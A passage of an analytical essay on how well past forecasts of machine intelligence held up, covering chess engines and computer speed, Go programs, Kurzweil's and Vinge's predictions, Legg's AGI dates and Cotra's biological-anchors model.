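Belle reached the rating of an American master, 2,200, in 1983. Someone could have used Thompson's result that year to estimate when a machine would reach 2,900. At 200 points per half-move, gaining 700 points would take 3.5 more half-moves of search. That would require a machine 6^3.5, or about 530, times as fast as Belle, examining 85 million positions a second. Computer speed would have to double nine times, which would take until 1996 at one doubling every 18 months or until 2001 at one every two years. The table shows how the dates change if each half-move adds fewer points.

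| Points per extra half-move | Speed needed, relative to Belle | Date if speed doubles every 18 months | Date if speed doubles every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 530 times | 1996 | 2001 |
| 150 | 4,300 times | 2001 | 2007 |
| 100 | 280,000 times | 2010 | 2019 |

Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3.5 points to 2.5 while examining about 200 million positions a second. The speed calculated in the first row is too low by a factor of only 2.4, and its two predicted dates fall on either side of the actual date of the win. But if Thompson's measurement had been too high by a factor of two, the predicted date would have been wrong by more than a decade.

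Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, reasoned in much the same way in his 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*. In *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), he explained that he had worked out how many moves ahead a program must look to play at champion level, then used the speed of special-purpose chess computers to find when one could search that far. He said that this gave 1998, which was "overly conservative by one year". The book's forecast was "by the year 2000", but Kurzweil's *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010) also uses the 1998 date. Both versions were right, but the later one makes the forecast sound more precise.

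#### The Deep Blue team's own forecast

Hsu and colleagues were designing the machine that became Deep Blue when they published their forecast in 1990. Their existing machine, Deep Thought, examined 750,000 positions a second and had recently performed at a rating above 2,600. They planned to reach a billion positions a second, about 1,300 times as many, which would let the new machine search four half-moves deeper. At the usual gain of 200 points per half-move, that would add 800 points, so they expected a rating of 3,400. They thought the new machine might beat Kasparov "perhaps as soon as 1992".

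They were too optimistic about the hardware, since Deep Blue arrived five years late with a fifth of the planned speed. They also overestimated how much each extra half-move of search would raise a machine's rating. Deep Blue was about 270 times as fast as Deep Thought, enough to search 3.1 half-moves deeper. At the 200 points per half-move they assumed, its rating should have been about 3,220. A machine with that rating would be expected to score about 5 points out of 6 against Kasparov, but Deep Blue scored 3.5. Six games are too few for an exact rating, but the result suggests a gain of about 115 points per half-move. This is consistent with Thompson's earlier finding that the gain per half-move declines at greater depths.

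Kasparov's forecasts were worse. In January 1988 a reporter asked him whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000, and he answered "No way". Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen ten months later. By 1990 Kasparov accepted that a machine examining a billion positions a second might beat most grandmasters, but not himself or Anatoly Karpov, the previous champion. The engineers knew far less about chess than he did, but they had a measured trend to forecast from.

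#### Why ten years was far too short

Simon and Newell had no such trend to extrapolate when they predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Alex Bernstein had only just written a program that could play a complete game, and nobody could have measured a rate of improvement from that one program.

In *ROBOT*, Moravec (1998) put the rating of chess programs at 800 in 1956 and over 2,700 in 1997. Closing that gap in ten years would have required a gain of 190 points a year, about four times the actual rate. In 1967, the prediction's deadline, the program MacHack drew one game and lost four in its first tournament. A forecaster in 1957 who assumed the 40 to 50 points a year that programs later gained would have predicted that they would close the gap between 1995 and 2004.

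McCarthy made a similar mistake in 1968, when he bet the chess master David Levy that a program would beat him within ten years. Levy won the bet. He was rated about 2,380, and the best programs did not pass 2,000 until 1979.

### How much of the gain came from hardware?

A successful forecast from speed does not show that speed caused all of the improvement. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) compared 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019. A tenfold increase in computing was associated with 242 more rating points, and differences in computing explained 88% of the variation in ratings. The remaining 12% is not a reliable measure of how much better programs contributed, because machines and methods improved together and a comparison across years can't separate their effects. In their conclusion, the researchers allow for this by counting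 the changes in method needed to use faster machines as part of computing's contribution.

Grace attributed roughly half of the progress to hardware, though her estimates varied widely. She doubted an earlier claim by Levy and Monroe Newborn that every half-move gained through faster hardware between 1978 and 1989 had added 200 points. That would account for the whole rise in programs' ratings, implying that eleven years of programming had achieved almost nothing. Grace also compared two versions of the program Rybka on equal hardware, and the later one was about 200 points stronger. Across six areas of computing, including factoring large numbers and simulating physics, she found that better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as hardware.

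#### Old programs on new machines

Running programs of different ages on the same computer is a more direct test. Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, did this with the 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. The old version needed 32 times as much computing to match the new one, while good home processors had become only about eight times as fast over those years. Better programming therefore contributed more than better hardware, by about five doublings to three.

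The faster processor closed 189 rating points of the gap between the two versions. Matches between them put the gap at 631 points, so the processor closed 30% of it. A ratings list based on games against many other programs put the gap at only 379 points, which makes the processor's share 50%. Playing a program against other versions of itself seems to exaggerate the value of any improvement, which is another reason to think that Belle's 200 points per half-move was too high.

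The advantage of newer programs over older ones is larger when more time separates them. Rebel 6, a leading program of the mid-1990s, played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13 on the same modern computer. It drew 18 and lost the rest. The modern computer gave Rebel about 200 times as much computing as it had used in the 1990s, but this raised its rating by only about 270 points. That is less than a quarter of the gap between the two programs when each runs on a computer of its own time.

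#### New programs on old machines

Running modern chess software on old computers gives even less support to the view that progress depends on hardware. Thompson and colleagues mention an estimate that a modern program on a 100-megahertz home computer from 1994 would have played as well as Kasparov. On a similar machine, Stockfish 8 could examine only about 6,000 positions a second, while Deep Blue examined 200 million. By this estimate, Deep Blue had far more computing power than it needed to beat Kasparov. This also weakens Moravec's use of Deep Blue to support his estimate of the brain's computing power, because the home computer had less than 100 MIPS.

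Someone might not have been able to write the modern program in 1994, because developers improve chess programs by having them play enormous numbers of test games, which takes later hardware. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (Christiano, 2021) therefore divides progress into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. It gives an imaginary case in which a new program beats an old one with 1% of the old hardware, while the old program would need 10,000 times the new hardware to catch up. Software has improved a hundredfold by the first measure and ten-thousandfold by the second. The share of progress due to hardware therefore depends on the level of play at which it is measured.

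For predicting when Deep Blue would win, it mattered more that software and hardware together kept ratings rising steadily. Deep Thought was rated 400 points above Belle but was less than five times as fast. At 200 points per extra half-move of search, the added speed explains about 170 of those points. Deep Thought's designers had also added a method for looking further ahead when a player has only one good reply, and had tuned its scoring of positions on 900 master games. From Deep Thought to Deep Blue, the rating rose by little more than half of what the 200-point rule predicted from the increase in speed. From Belle to Deep Blue, the gain was about 190 points per half-move, very close to the rule, but only because better programming made up for the declining value of speed.

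### Go and learned judgement

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that "it may be a hundred years", or perhaps longer, before a computer beat people at Go.

Hut had good reasons to think that a machine like Deep Blue would fail at Go. A typical position in Go has about 250 legal moves, against 38 in chess. With ideal pruning, each half-move multiplies the number of positions to search by about 16 in Go and six in chess, so a thousandfold increase in speed adds 2.5 half-moves in Go and nearly four in chess. That difference is too small to explain a delay of decades. The more serious problem was scoring the positions at the end of the search. A chess program can get a fair estimate by counting pieces. In Go, all stones are worth the same,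 and whether a group will survive may depend on moves far beyond the search, so looking a little further ahead helps little without a better way to score positions.

Grace found that Go programs had gained about one stone a year for three decades. A stone of handicap is an extra stone that the weaker player places on the board before the game starts. In the mid-1990s the best program could beat strong teenage players when given a handicap of 13 stones. At one stone a year, a program would have played them as equals by about 2008 and reached champion level a few years later. Extrapolating from skill in this way, without reference to hardware, would have been much more accurate than Hut's guess.

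Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, was the first large change of method in computer Go. The program evaluates a position by playing many quick, partly random games from it to the end, rather than by applying rules, and gives more attention to moves that win more often. With this method, faster computers helped a good deal. At middle skill levels, a program won about 65% of its games against a copy with half the computing power, a gain of roughly 100 rating points per doubling. As in chess, further doublings added less and less.

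Google DeepMind made the second change with AlphaGo. It trained neural networks on millions of positions from games between strong human players, and then on games that AlphaGo played against itself. One network suggested promising moves, and another estimated the chance of winning from a position. AlphaGo combined their outputs with Monte Carlo search. In 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. In March 2016, 19 years after Hut's forecast of a hundred years, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, 4–1.

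AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had, but it did far more work on each. Thompson and colleagues roughly estimate that it used at least 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue, and training the networks took more computing still. AlphaGo's victory therefore depended on hardware growth that made learning practical rather than growth that deepened the old kind of search. A commenter on Christiano's post points to KataGo, a later program that also uses a trained network. On a single processor core and with almost no search, it plays better than older programs can on large computer clusters.

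Thompson and colleagues found that ten times as much computing power was associated with 246 more rating points in Go, almost the same as in chess. But differences in computing power explained only 49% of the variation in Go ratings, compared with 88% in chess. The Go relation was of no use to Hut, because almost all the programs it was based on came later.

### When a speed curve gives a date

To forecast skill from computer speed, a forecaster needs a measured relation between the two. Thompson had measured one for chess by about 1980, but there was none for Go until Monte Carlo search. The measurements should also extend close to the skill level being forecast. Hsu and colleagues took a relation found in weaker programs, extrapolated it 800 points into an untested range, and predicted far too high a rating.

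Forecasting from computer speed also requires the programs' method to stay broadly the same. From the 1970s to 1997, the best chess programs all relied on fast search, which their designers improved gradually, so old measurements remained a fair guide. In Go, the method changed twice in ten years, and each change made earlier measurements of little use. A forecaster who expects the method to change can still extrapolate skill directly, as with the handicap stones, but that forecast doesn't use computer speed.

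Finally, the forecast needs a clear endpoint, and chess had an unusually good one. Everyone could see who won the match, and the best human players hardly improved over time. Magnus Carlsen's record rating of 2,882, set in 2014, was only 31 points above Kasparov's best, while programs were gaining about that much every year.

Researchers have measured how computing power affects the accuracy of weather forecasts, but weather forecasting has no such threshold for success. According to Thompson and colleagues, ten times as much computing reduces the error in American three-day temperature forecasts by a third of a degree Fahrenheit. The error was 3 degrees in 2017, and computing power had grown by 48% a year. If both trends continued, the error would fall to 2 degrees in about 2035. In 1964, RAND asked its experts when weather forecasts would become reliable. Using these trends to answer that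 question requires first deciding how small an error counts as reliable.

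## Forecasts made in the 1990s by Kurzweil and Vinge

By the 1990s, the year 2000 was so close that most forecasts of thinking machines gave later dates. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge mostly chose dates in the 2020s or later, and like Moravec they based their forecasts on the growth of computer hardware. Kurzweil also made well over a hundred smaller forecasts for 2009 and about a hundred for 2019. People who have scored these, including Kurzweil himself, have rated between 7% and 94% of them correct.

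### Kurzweil's forecasts of 1990

In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), Kurzweil expected a computer to pass the Turing test between 2020 and 2070. He made several other forecasts for around 2000, including that a computer would defeat the chess champion. He expected that early in the new century, people would carry portable computers with wireless links to libraries and databases around the world. Translating telephones would let callers talk to each other in different languages, and computers would drive cars with the help of sensors along the road.

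Kurzweil also described a computer for schoolchildren, in a passage he reprinted in his 2010 review of his own record. It would be the size of a large book, connect wirelessly, understand spoken language and have a screen as easy to read as paper. He expected it to be available "around the end of this century" and schools to take another ten years to adopt it.

Kurzweil was right about computer equipment and computer networks but too early about language and driving. By 2000 people could buy light laptops, some with wireless connections, and the World Wide Web gave them access to far more information than any single library held. But their laptops could not understand ordinary speech, nobody sold a general translating telephone, and people still drove their own cars.

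John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, thought Kurzweil had received too much credit for predicting the network. In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), he pointed out that the French government had been giving telephone subscribers free terminals since 1981. By 1987 the French were using almost three million of them to look up phone numbers, book tickets and meet strangers. In the United States, about forty online services had 750,000 customers that year.

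This objection concerns Kurzweil's originality, not his accuracy, and some people at the time did doubt that Americans would ever want such services. Rennie himself quotes a 1987 newspaper article that called the idea of an electronic society "illusory". He also cites World Bank estimates that the number of people with internet access grew from 2 million in 1990 to 124 million in 2000, or about six doublings. These figures seem to cover only the United States. Like Kahn and Wiener in 1967, Kurzweil did well when he extended an existing trend in equipment.

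### Vinge's thirty years

In March 1993 Vinge told a conference sponsored by NASA that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence. Like Good, he expected such an intelligence to design still better ones, and in the published talk, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he thought this would happen too quickly for anyone to foresee what would follow. The writer Charles Platt had remarked that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. Vinge therefore added fixed dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

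Vinge said he based his forecast largely on the steady growth of hardware, and cited Moravec's *Mind Children*. He listed four ways superhuman intelligence might arise: a single computer, a large network, a close link between people and computers, or biological improvement of the brain. The first three depended mainly on better hardware.

Vinge reported that experts disagreed widely about how much computing power would match a brain's, but he did not calculate a date. At a workshop in 1992, some thought that the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Most accepted Moravec's view that computers would match it in ten to forty years. Others suspected that single neurons do so much computing that existing machines might be ten billion times too slow. If computing power doubles every 18 months, closing a gap of a thousand takes 15 years and closing a gap of ten billion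 takes 50. Counting from 1992, that gives dates of 2007 and 2042. Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 covers most of that period.

Unusually, Vinge also described what would happen if he was wrong. Hardware growth would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the design of increasingly complex chips. Processor clock speeds did level off in about 2005, but because of heat rather than design difficulties, and the number of components on a chip kept growing.

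The thirty years ended in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, when no machine surpassed people in general intelligence. Vinge could still have defended his forecast, because he had predicted only the "technological means", and someone might have had sufficient hardware without knowing how to use it. His fixed dates are easier to judge. As he expected, superhuman intelligence did not arrive before 2005. His later limit, 2030, is still four years away.

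### Armstrong's two assessments

Kurzweil's next book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. He based these forecasts on what he called the law of accelerating returns. He argued that the price-performance of computing grows faster than a simple exponential because engineers use each generation of technology to build the next. He also argued that whenever one kind of component reaches its limits, the pressure to keep improving produces another. By his count, integrated circuits were the fifth kind since the 1890 census, and a sixth would follow.

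Stuart Armstrong, who had also analysed the 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, divided the chapter on 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to mark each one as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) gives the results from nine volunteers who answered him directly and from a separate group on Youtopia, a website where volunteers earned points.

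Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019 with 105 statements. He told the assessors to ignore how difficult or trivial a prediction was, as well as the pandemic that began soon afterwards. Thirty-four people, 24 of whom judged the whole list, made 3,078 judgements. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, 12% were "true", 12% "weakly true", 10% "cannot decide", 15% "weakly false" and 52% "false".

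| Assessors | Year forecast | True or weakly true | Cannot decide | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine direct volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

The direct volunteers' 42% is close to the 45% that Albright's judges gave Kahn and Wiener, who had looked three times as far ahead. Armstrong thought even 30% was much better than chance, because many of the predictions were specific. When a reader asked what the chance rate was, he admitted that his judgment was only an impression and that he saw no decent way to calculate the rate.

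The percentages for 2019 are shares of the assessors' judgements, not of predictions. If we average the marks for each prediction, only 3 of the 105 averages are closest to "true", and 32 are closest to "false". The assessors often disagreed, so many of the averages fall in between.

Some readers suggested that Kurzweil was right about what would happen but about ten years early. Rescoring the 2019 list in 2029 would be a weak test of this. Most of the predictions are that some technology will exist or be common, and such predictions usually stay true once they come true. Kurzweil's score should therefore rise with time whether or not he had a good sense of the order of events.

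### How one forecaster scored both 7% and 86%

Kurzweil counted 147 predictions for 2009. He marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong, and added the first two groups together to get 86%. Earlier in 2010 he had counted 108 predictions in the same book and marked 102 of them (94%) as correct or essentially correct.

A programmer who reviewed the records of several futurists in 2022 found that 4 of 59 predictions by Kurzweil were correct, or 7%. He used Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions, which covers several books and target years from 1985 to 2019, so the two scores are for sets that only partly overlap. Both sets include many of the predictions for 2009, and the two judges disagreed about those.

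Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 "cables are disappearing". He marked this correct because people were using more wireless devices, and pointed out that he had not said the cables would already be gone. The programmer marked it wrong because cables had not come close to disappearing even by 2022. Both readings of the present tense are defensible, but on Kurzweil's reading the prediction was hard to get wrong, because it required only that wireless devices become somewhat more common.

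Kurzweil also predicted that computers would range in size from rings, pins and credit cards up to thin books. He later called this essentially correct, citing wrist computers and a music player not much larger than a credit card. The programmer required every item on the list to be true, and he accepted only the book-sized computers.

The score also depends on how judges divide sentences into separate predictions, as with Watkins's list of 1900. Kurzweil predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer in *Assessing Kurzweil* marked the first part false and the second true, so half of the forecast counted as correct although its only bold part had failed.

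Kurzweil's leniency about dates is a smaller problem than how he interpreted his own predictions. He counted a prediction as essentially correct if he expected it to come true within a year or two, because he had meant his chapters to describe decades. If those 12 predictions are not counted as correct, his score falls only from 86% to 78%. He also marked as correct his prediction that computers across the internet would form virtual supercomputers with the hardware capacity of a human brain, which he put at 20 million billion calculations a second. The most powerful example he gave ran at about a fifth of that speed.

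The volunteers' scores are the best of these, since the volunteers had no reputation to protect and nobody chose them for being severe. But the volunteers came from a small online community, and their two groups' scores differed by 12 percentage points on the same list. Somewhat under half of the forecasts for 2009, and about a quarter of those for 2019, were probably at least roughly right.

### The brain-sized computer of 2019

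Kurzweil's main hardware forecast for 2019 is easier to check. He predicted that a computer with the computing power of a human brain would cost $1,000 that year, although elsewhere in the book he gives the price as $4,000, both in 1999 dollars. He estimated the brain's computing power at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second. This is 200 times Moravec's 1998 estimate, if one calculation equals one instruction.

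The blog post *kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019) compared this with Apple's iMac Pro, which cost at least $5,000 and could do 11 trillion operations a second. That figure is its graphics chip's rating for 32-bit numbers, and is about 1,800 times below the forecast. Nvidia's RTX 2080 Ti graphics card offered cheaper computing power in 2019. It had a list price of $999 and could do about 13.4 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers. On 16-bit numbers, its special circuits could do about 108 trillion, but only for multiplying matrices, the main operation in neural networks.

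| Price in the book | In 2019 dollars | What it bought | Shortfall at 32 bits | Shortfall at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | about $1,500 | A basic computer with one card | 1,500 times | 190 times |
| $4,000 | about $6,100 | A computer with four cards | 370 times | 46 times |

Kurzweil's forecast was far too high on any of these readings. At 32-bit precision, the card that met Moravec's forecast in 2025 still ran at only about 1/190 of the speed Kurzweil had expected for 2019.

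Kurzweil's forecast for 2009 was much more accurate. He expected a $1,000 computer to do about a trillion calculations a second, and by that year a graphics card costing about $500 could do 0.9 trillion. To go from a trillion to 2 × 10^16 in the next ten years, computing power per dollar had to grow 20,000-fold, doubling every eight months. At 32-bit precision, it actually grew about 13-fold, doubling every 2.7 years.

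The 1,500-fold error has two parts. Doubling every year, which was already an optimistic assumption, would have given about 10^15 calculations a second by 2019, so Kurzweil's assumption that growth would speed up accounts for a factor of 20. The remaining factor of about 75 arose because actual growth was slower than one doubling a year.

The slowdown happened partly because smaller transistors no longer ran much faster. Until about 2005, engineers who made a transistor 1.4 times smaller in each direction could fit twice as many into the same area, lower the voltage by a factor of 1.4, and run the chip 1.4 times as fast. Each transistor then used half as much power, so twice as many produced no more heat than before. This gave 2.8 times as much computing from the same area and power.

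The voltage could not keep falling, because transistors that switch at very low voltages leak current even when they are off. Without lower voltages, packing in more transistors and running them faster would have overheated the chip, so manufacturers kept adding transistors but stopped raising clock speeds. The iMac Pro of 2019 ran at 3.2 billion cycles a second, about the same as a good desktop processor of 2003. The extra transistors helped mainly with the kind of parallel work that graphics cards do.

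By Kurzweil's theory, a new kind of component should have taken over at this point. He expected three-dimensional lattices of carbon nanotubes to be a prevalent form of circuitry by 2019, but manufacturers still used silicon then. The trend had continued through four changes of component. This was some evidence that it would continue through a fifth, but it did not indicate when a replacement would be ready.

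Supercomputers came closer to Kurzweil's forecast. He expected them to reach 2 × 10^16 operations a second by 2009, and IBM's Sequoia reached that speed in 2012, at its theoretical peak. Kurzweil called the forecast essentially correct. But supercomputers were improving so quickly that, although they reached the predicted speed only three years late, the fastest machine in 2009 ran at less than a tenth of it.

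### Equipment, products and abilities

The overall scores mix forecasts about what computers would be like, what people would buy or use, and what machines would be able to do. Kurzweil published a verdict on each of his 26 predictions for computers in 2009. His verdicts are generous, but he judged all the predictions himself, so it is fair to compare one kind of prediction with another.

Three of the 26 were mainly about machine abilities: dictation more accurate than a human typist's, conversation with computers about routine business, and recognition of an owner's face. He marked the face recognition as correct and the other two as partially correct. Of the remaining 23, he marked 18 as correct, 3 as essentially correct and 2 as partially correct. Elsewhere in the review, he marked translating telephones as "essentially correct" and doctors routinely consulting computer systems by voice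 as "partially correct". Even by his own marking, his forecasts about language did worse than those about equipment. These are only a few predictions, but they show the same difference as his 1990 forecasts.

Among the predictions for 2019, those about products did worst. The assessors unanimously judged five predictions false, all about virtual reality or artificial touch. One was that telephone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images so convincing that people might not know whether the other person was really there. Another was that "fully convincing" artificial touch would be widely available. The two predictions rated highest, both about society, were that there would still be an underclass and that people would worry about privacy while databases recorded almost everything they did.

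Hardware can have little effect on how people choose to use computers. For example, Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 most meetings, and most contact between teachers and students, would take place at a distance. Neither forecast had come true by the end of that year, but both did in many countries a few months later, when the pandemic closed offices and schools. People already had the necessary computers but had not wanted to use them that way.

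Kurzweil's predictions about machine abilities in 2019 turned out better than his hardware forecast would suggest. A reader who reviewed the list again for *Assessing Kurzweil* in 2020 noticed that several software predictions had come true only in the previous few years. People could use translation programs in ordinary conversation, and deaf people could wear glasses that displayed captions of what others said. The reader thought nobody could have predicted this in 1999 by extrapolating from the performance of that era's translation and speech programs. Kurzweil also correctly expected neural networks to be widely used, but he expected the same of genetic algorithms, which mattered much less.

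Other forecasts about language came true a few years late. Kurzweil had expected people in 2019 to communicate with computers mainly through speech and gestures instead of the keyboard, and to form relationships with artificial personalities. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, millions of people began having long conversations with computers, though most of them typed, and some treated a chatbot as a friend or partner. Kurzweil had also predicted that computers would produce serious work in all the arts, and programs that could draw a picture from a written description became popular in 2022.

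These abilities arrived within a few years of Kurzweil's forecast, although a $1,000 computer had perhaps a thousandth of the power he expected. Companies trained and ran the programs in data centres, so they were not limited by the price of one household computer. This counts against his estimate of the hardware needed at least as much as it supports his dates.

### The date of 2029

In 1999 Kurzweil replaced his predicted range of 2020 to 2070 for a computer passing the Turing test with a single year, 2029. In 2002 he bet Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, $20,000 that a computer would pass by then. Their rules are much stricter than those of the five-minute tests that language models have passed since 2025. Three judges each interview the computer and three people, for two hours apiece. The computer must convince at least two of the judges that it is human. The judges also rank all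 four by how human they seem, and the computer must rank at least as high as two of the three people.

Kurzweil reasoned that hardware would match the brain by about 2020 and that researchers would then need roughly another decade to learn how the brain works and copy its methods. In 2010 he still expected them to simulate a whole brain by about 2029. He also mentioned a Swiss project that aimed to simulate the human neocortex, the brain's outer layer, by 2018, but the project did not meet that goal. The language models that pass short Turing tests learned from text, not from brain scans.

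Kurzweil's hardware schedule for 2029 has failed even more clearly. He expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of a thousand human brains by then, or 2 × 10^19 calculations a second. The best graphics card of 2025 performed about 10^14 32-bit calculations a second, roughly 190,000 times fewer. If a machine reaches human-level intelligence by 2029, Kurzweil's date will have been right even though the hardware forecast behind it was wrong.

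Kurzweil has nevertheless kept his date of 2029 for AI that can match people, repeating it in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). In his 2010 review, he had conceded that Kapor would win their bet if a machine passed the test in 2033 instead, but said his own vision of the future would still be "essentially correct".

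## Computing power and AI capability since 2000

After 2000, researchers began to measure how the performance of AI models changes with the amount of computing used to train them, so forecasters no longer had to rely only on comparisons with the brain. The relation turned out to be strong. But since about 2012, companies have increased training compute mainly by spending more money, so a forecaster who followed only the price of chips would have missed most of the growth.

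### Legg's date of 2028

By 2009, Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind the following year, had been predicting for ten years that roughly human-level AI would arrive in 2025. He worked out his probabilities more carefully in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009). His most likely year was 2025, but the average of his distribution was 2028 because he put some weight on the 2030s. He was 90% confident that the date would fall between 2018 and 2036.

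Legg's post began with a graph of the fastest supercomputers of the previous fifty years. He predicted that they would reach about 10^18 operations a second by 2020 and thought they were heading for 10^20 before 2030. The fastest machine of 2020, Japan's Fugaku, reached 4.4 × 10^17, and an American machine passed 10^18 in 2022. His ten-year forecast was therefore good, only two years early. His 2030 figure looks too high for the 64-bit arithmetic in his graph, since the record in 2025 was about 1.8 × 10^18. But in the 16-bit arithmetic that AI companies use for training, a data centre with 100,000 chips could reach 10^20 by 2024.

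Legg concluded that computing power was unlikely to be the obstacle any more, and that the main question was whether people could find the right algorithms. Faster computers would still help, because researchers could use them to search for algorithms and could get by with less efficient ones. His hardware forecast supported his claim that there would be enough computing power, but he based his date on a guess about research rather than on matching a computer to a brain.

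Legg based that guess on neuroscience and machine learning. Neuroscientists had found that the brain learns from rewards in much the same way as some existing programs, which adjust their predictions of future reward as new evidence arrives. Nobody understood the cortex nearly as well. He guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce models of sequences powerful enough to do what the cortex does. Language models are models of sequences, and they were improving quickly by 2019, although most of the methods he listed did not lead to them.

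The researcher Carl Shulman asked in a comment how Legg could be 90% sure of such a narrow range when other experts disagreed, some of them strongly, such as Josh Tenenbaum of MIT. Legg replied that few people followed both neuroscience and AI, and that those he had asked gave similar dates. He admitted that his sample was probably biased.

At the end of 2011 Legg kept his dates and added a nearer forecast. He expected a "proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning a single system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a common name for human-level AI.) By the end of 2019 separate programs could do each of these things. In 2022 DeepMind introduced Gato, a single network that could caption pictures, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm, but did not handle sound.

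In November 2026 Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. By minimal AGI he means an agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Full AGI could also match exceptional achievements, such as developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies, and he expected it three to six years later.

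His date has therefore barely moved in 17 years, which is unusual. But in 2009 he described the AI only as "roughly human level", so a machine that meets his newer, minimal definition in 2027 may not be what he originally predicted.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a much more detailed calculation in 2020. She estimated when somebody could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Moravec had instead estimated when people could afford a computer able to run a mind.

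Her main method has four steps:

1. Estimate the brain's computing speed. Cotra's central figure was 10^15 operations a second, about ten times Moravec's estimate of 1998.
2. Estimate the speed at which an equally capable AI model would run. She allowed ten times the brain's figure, or 10^16, in case engineers' designs were less efficient than evolution's.
3. Multiply by the amount of experience the model needs in training, in seconds. This gives the training compute.
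4. Find the year in which a company or government could afford that much, given the growth of spending, the falling price of computing and algorithmic progress.

The third step is the least certain. When a model is trained to predict the next word, each prediction can be checked at once, but when it is trained to run a business, it may take months to see whether a decision worked. As an illustration, if training took 10^14 examples of one second each, at 10^16 operations per second, it would take 10^30 operations in total. If each example lasted an hour, the total would be 3.6 × 10^33, and if each lasted a year, about 3 × 10^37. OpenAI used about 3 × 10^23 operations to train GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020.

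Cotra combined these estimates with others that started from different biological facts. One used the computing a brain does while a person grows up. At 10^15 operations a second for thirty years (about a billion seconds), that is 10^24 operations. In 2024 Meta trained LLaMa-3.1-405B with nearly 40 times that much and did not get human-level AI, so this amount was not enough with the methods of that year. Cotra had given this estimate little weight. Another estimate used the computing done by all animal brains over the whole of evolution, but it counted only nematode worms because other animals hardly changed the total.

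She took a weighted average of the estimates and got a median date of about 2050. In 2022 she moved her own median to 2040.

#### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Yudkowsky argued in his 2021 dialogue that no comparison with the brain can give a date. Brains and computers get their results in different ways, so a forecaster can't reliably infer how much of a resource one needs from how much the other uses. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. He also argued that the computing required keeps changing because researchers find new methods. A forecaster would need to know how much computing the eventual method takes, and nobody knows that until someone invents it.

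Karnofsky replied that Yudkowsky had misunderstood the purpose of the estimate. Cotra had asked how long it would take to reach transformative AI by training neural networks roughly as people already did but with far more computing power. If someone found a better method first, transformative AI would come sooner. On this view, the calculation gives a rough latest date rather than a best guess.

This answer is reasonable, but it concedes a good deal. A latest date of 2050 is compatible with AI in 2027 or 2049, and readers who wanted a median had used the figure as one. The latest date also holds only if the estimated computing power would be enough, which Yudkowsky doubted.

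Cotra's method has held up better since then than her date. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, an early 2026 review, points out that no wholly new approach had replaced the training of large neural networks, and that progress had continued to follow computing power. But Yudkowsky had also argued that AI would probably arrive before 2050, because people would look for something better if existing methods were going to take that long. Most current forecasts are earlier than 2050, so he may well have been right about the date but wrong, so far, about the need for a new approach.

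#### Why Cotra's date was late

Cotra's estimate of the brain's computing power probably mattered less than her estimate of how fast computing would grow. She combined computing and algorithmic progress into "effective compute", which doubles if a company uses twice as much computing or finds a method that needs half as much. Astral Codex Ten recounts that in 2025 John Crox compared such forecasts with Epoch AI's data for the previous five years. Cotra's figures implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it had grown 10.7-fold a year.

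Suppose that transformative AI needs a trillion times as much effective compute as GPT-3. At 3.6-fold a year, that takes 22 years. At 10.7-fold, it takes less than 12. By comparison, an error of a factor of a thousand in the estimate of the brain would move the date by only three to five years. (Cotra's median was later than this simple division suggests, partly because she expected spending to stop growing so quickly.)

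Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra expected algorithms to improve about 1.3-fold a year, while Epoch AI's estimate is 3-fold. On a logarithmic scale, this difference accounts for about three quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7. Faster-than-expected growth in computing power accounts for the rest.

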